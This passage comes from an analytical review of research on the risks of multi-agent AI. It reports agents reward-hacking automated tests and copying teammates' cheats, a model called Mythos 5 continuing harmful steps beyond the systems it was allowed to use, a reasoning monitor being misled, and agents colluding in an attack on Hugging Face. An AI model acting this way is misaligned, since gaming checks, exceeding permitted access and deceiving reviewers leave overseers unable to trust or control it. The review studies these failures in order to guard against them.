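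Another finding with support from several kinds of agent is that instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. CAMEL's agents, for instance, seldom swapped roles early in a conversation. Anthropic found something similar when it restarted the Mythos 5 incident near the harmful steps and inserted a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task:

| Steps by the model between the reminder and the decision | Runs in which it stopped |
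|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. The causes may differ, since CAMEL's agents were drifting out of a role and Mythos 5 was continuing with a plan. But the pattern appeared in models three years apart, both in agents that could only talk and in agents that acted on real systems. A designer could usefully learn from role-play to repeat an important instruction just before a risky step.

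The incidents also suggest that an agent can mislead its reviewer. Anthropic checked whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have caught them. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, after reading the reasoning, the monitor also concluded that everything was simulated. Pitre and colleagues' debating agents similarly gave in to wrong majorities. A reviewer should therefore probably see an agent's work before its explanation, or never see the explanation.

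*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about teams. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the prompt said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely cheated alone.

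Cheating also carried over to new work. When agents moved on to a different problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record was empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection, because most agents copied one even when it was marked as rejected in the shared record. But after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, close to the 33% who cheated with nothing to copy. If the conditions were comparable, the review may have removed most of the effect of seeing the cheat. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record still seems a sensible precaution, and a firm could test it.

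These experiments changed one thing at a time and used several current models, so they are better evidence about working agents than any single transcript from a simulated company. They also suggest that a test of one agent may not predict how it will behave in a group. Reid and colleagues make the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, a model with a low score on Gray Swan's test might cheat much more often beside a teammate that had cheated and got away with it.

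Agents do influence one another outside such experiments. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated before attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Reid and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input. Many role-play simulations run one model in every role, which is a weakness when the agents stand in for a varied group of people. It is less of a weakness when they stand in for the agents of a firm that also plans to use one model throughout, because the simulated agents can then fail together as the firm's agents could.

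Findings about character have less support. CGMI's shy pupil, AgentSchool's opinion leaders and the job fair's boasting all depend on how a particular model fills in a short character description, which an agent at work may not have. Agents in a firm might not boast at all if they never have to apply for anything.

For risks that a simulation reveals, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and combining simulations with data from actual use. A firm that wanted a hiring agent could start with invented applicants, as Li and colleagues did. It could next test the agent on old applications from people whose later performance the firm knows, and then let the agent make recommendations that human recruiters check before any applicant gets a reply. Each stage would bring the tools, data and consequences closer to those of the real job,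 and a problem that appeared only at a later stage would show what the earlier ones had left out.
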